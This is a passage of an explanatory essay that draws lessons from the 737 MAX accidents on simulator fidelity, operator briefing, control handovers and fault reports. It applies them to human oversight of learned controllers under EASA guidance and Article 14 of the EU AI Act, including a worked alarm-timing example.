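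Simulators also have to reproduce control forces accurately. In 2019, Boeing acknowledged that its MAX simulators had not properly reproduced how hard the hand trim wheel becomes to turn. A crew could have practised the right procedure and still expected the wheel to turn easily. Ethiopian Airlines owned a MAX simulator, but the captain of Flight 302 had reportedly not trained on it. Given this flaw, that training might not have helped him much with the wheel.

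Boeing designed the MAX so that pilots of earlier 737s could switch to it after computer-based lessons, without simulator training. After the accidents, the FAA required simulator sessions before pilots could fly the redesigned aircraft. The 2020 law also forbids manufacturers from promising airlines a particular level of training before the FAA has decided what pilots need.

#### Telling operators what the machine can do

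Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, partly on the grounds that unnecessary detail could confuse them. The argument has some merit, since pilots can't think about every line of software while flying. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a narrower complaint from pilots, who wanted to know about software that could take control of the aircraft away from them.

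In November 2018, Boeing officials told the pilots' union at American Airlines that the trained pilot was part of the system and served as its backup. They also argued that the procedure for a trim runaway was the same whatever caused it. The Denpasar crew's experience gives this argument some support, because they stopped MCAS without knowing it existed. But they took more than three and a half minutes to do so, and a pilot who knows a function exists can at least consider it as a cause. Boeing could easily have provided a short description of what the function moves, when it acts and how to stop it.

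The same description is useful for a learned controller. Engineers can't write out its rule, but they can tell operators which controls it can move, how far and how fast, and in which conditions it performed badly during testing.

#### Handing over a control that is misbehaving

The captain of Lion Air 610 handed over the aircraft without explaining how much he was trimming. In a useful handover, the operator would tell the other person what the control keeps doing, what they have been doing about it and what happens when they stop. The captain could have said, "The tail keeps trimming nose-down, about every 15 seconds. I hold the switch until the column is light. If you don't, it gets worse."

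The handover takes about ten seconds to say, and the operator should keep correcting the fault while speaking. The person taking over should then repeat the correction aloud. The same handover would suit a shift change in a control room, where an operator may have spent hours nudging a valve back without thinking of it as a fault.

### How a fault report can fail: the days before Lion Air 610

Several people had a chance to catch the faulty sensor before the crew of Lion Air 610 flew with it. The sensor had been on a 737 flown by Malindo Air, Lion Air's Malaysian sister company. In late 2017 Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, rebuilt it and probably calibrated it wrongly. The FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate in October 2019 after finding that the company had not kept the required records or shown that it had suitable equipment and trained staff for the parts it repaired.

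The next chance came when a mechanic installed the sensor in Denpasar. He later supplied photographs as evidence of the work, but investigators found that they showed a different aircraft, so there is no reliable evidence that he did the installation test correctly. Investigators could have checked the test much more easily if he had recorded the measured angles and the aircraft's registration.

The captain of the next flight omitted the stick shaker and the cutout from his entry in the maintenance log. Mechanics in Jakarta treated the symptoms he had listed by flushing part of the system that measures speed and altitude and cleaning an electrical connector. Ground tests then showed no fault. The captain also wrote a safety report that mentioned the trim, but it did not reach the next crew.

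The House committee believes that news of the cutout could have helped the next pilots recognise the problem. It probably would have, if they had read and discussed it, but they did not discuss even the faults in the log. A complete log entry might have mattered more to the mechanics than to the pilots. A stall warning that lasted the whole flight and a tail that moved by itself are serious enough that the airline might well have grounded the aircraft.

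The captain's entry described what the displays showed but not what the crew had to do to keep flying. A good report covers both:

- what the control did, and whether it happened more than once
- which warnings appeared, and for how long
- which action stopped the movement
- whether the fault came back when the crew restored the automation

Operators don't need to know the cause to record any of this. For a learned controller, the report should also include the software version and a copy of the sensor recordings, because engineers may need the exact readings to reproduce the mistake.

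### Rules for AI, and the limits of a stop button

EASA, the European aviation regulator, sorts machine-learning systems into three levels in its 2024 concept paper. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and Level 3 systems are more autonomous. The guidance covers the first two levels. Under the guidance, developers should define the conditions in which a system is meant to work and monitor whether it is still within them. Any explanation of the system's output must also come early enough for the user to act on it. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications based on this work.

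Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override it, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state. The act also says they should remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automation.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in gas and electricity supply. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

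Most of the act does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, but EU authorities must take its requirements into account when they write new rules under existing aviation and vehicle laws. A learned flight controller therefore has to satisfy EASA's rules, and Article 14 can affect it only through those rules.

The act sets no response time, but a working stop button may not be enough if the operator can't respond in time. Suppose a learned controller manages the pressure in a gas network, which is normally 4 bar and must not exceed 5 bar. A wrong command opens a valve, and the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a minute, reaching the limit in ten minutes. The operator needs three minutes to identify the cause and half a minute to press the button, and the valve takes another half-minute to close. The operator must therefore start looking for the cause within six minutes of the valve opening.

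An operator who needs four minutes to respond will be two minutes late if the pressure alarm sounds at 4.8 bar, when only two minutes remain. A faster button would save half a minute at most. Setting the alarm to sound at 4.4 bar would leave six minutes, giving the same operator two minutes to spare with the existing button.

On a plain reading, the first design fails Article 14's requirement for effective oversight, because its operator can interrupt the system but can't notice the problem early enough for that to matter. The wording is open to argument, since the act requires these abilities only as far as appropriate and proportionate. Technical standards could settle much of this argument by requiring developers to test the whole response with ordinary operators who don't expect the fault.

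The original 737 MAX had a stop control within the pilots' reach and a procedure they were supposed to know by heart, but the crew of Lion Air 610 never used the stop control. If tests show that many operators won't recognise a fault in time, the developer has to add an earlier alarm, tighter limits on the automated control or a monitor that acts without the operator.
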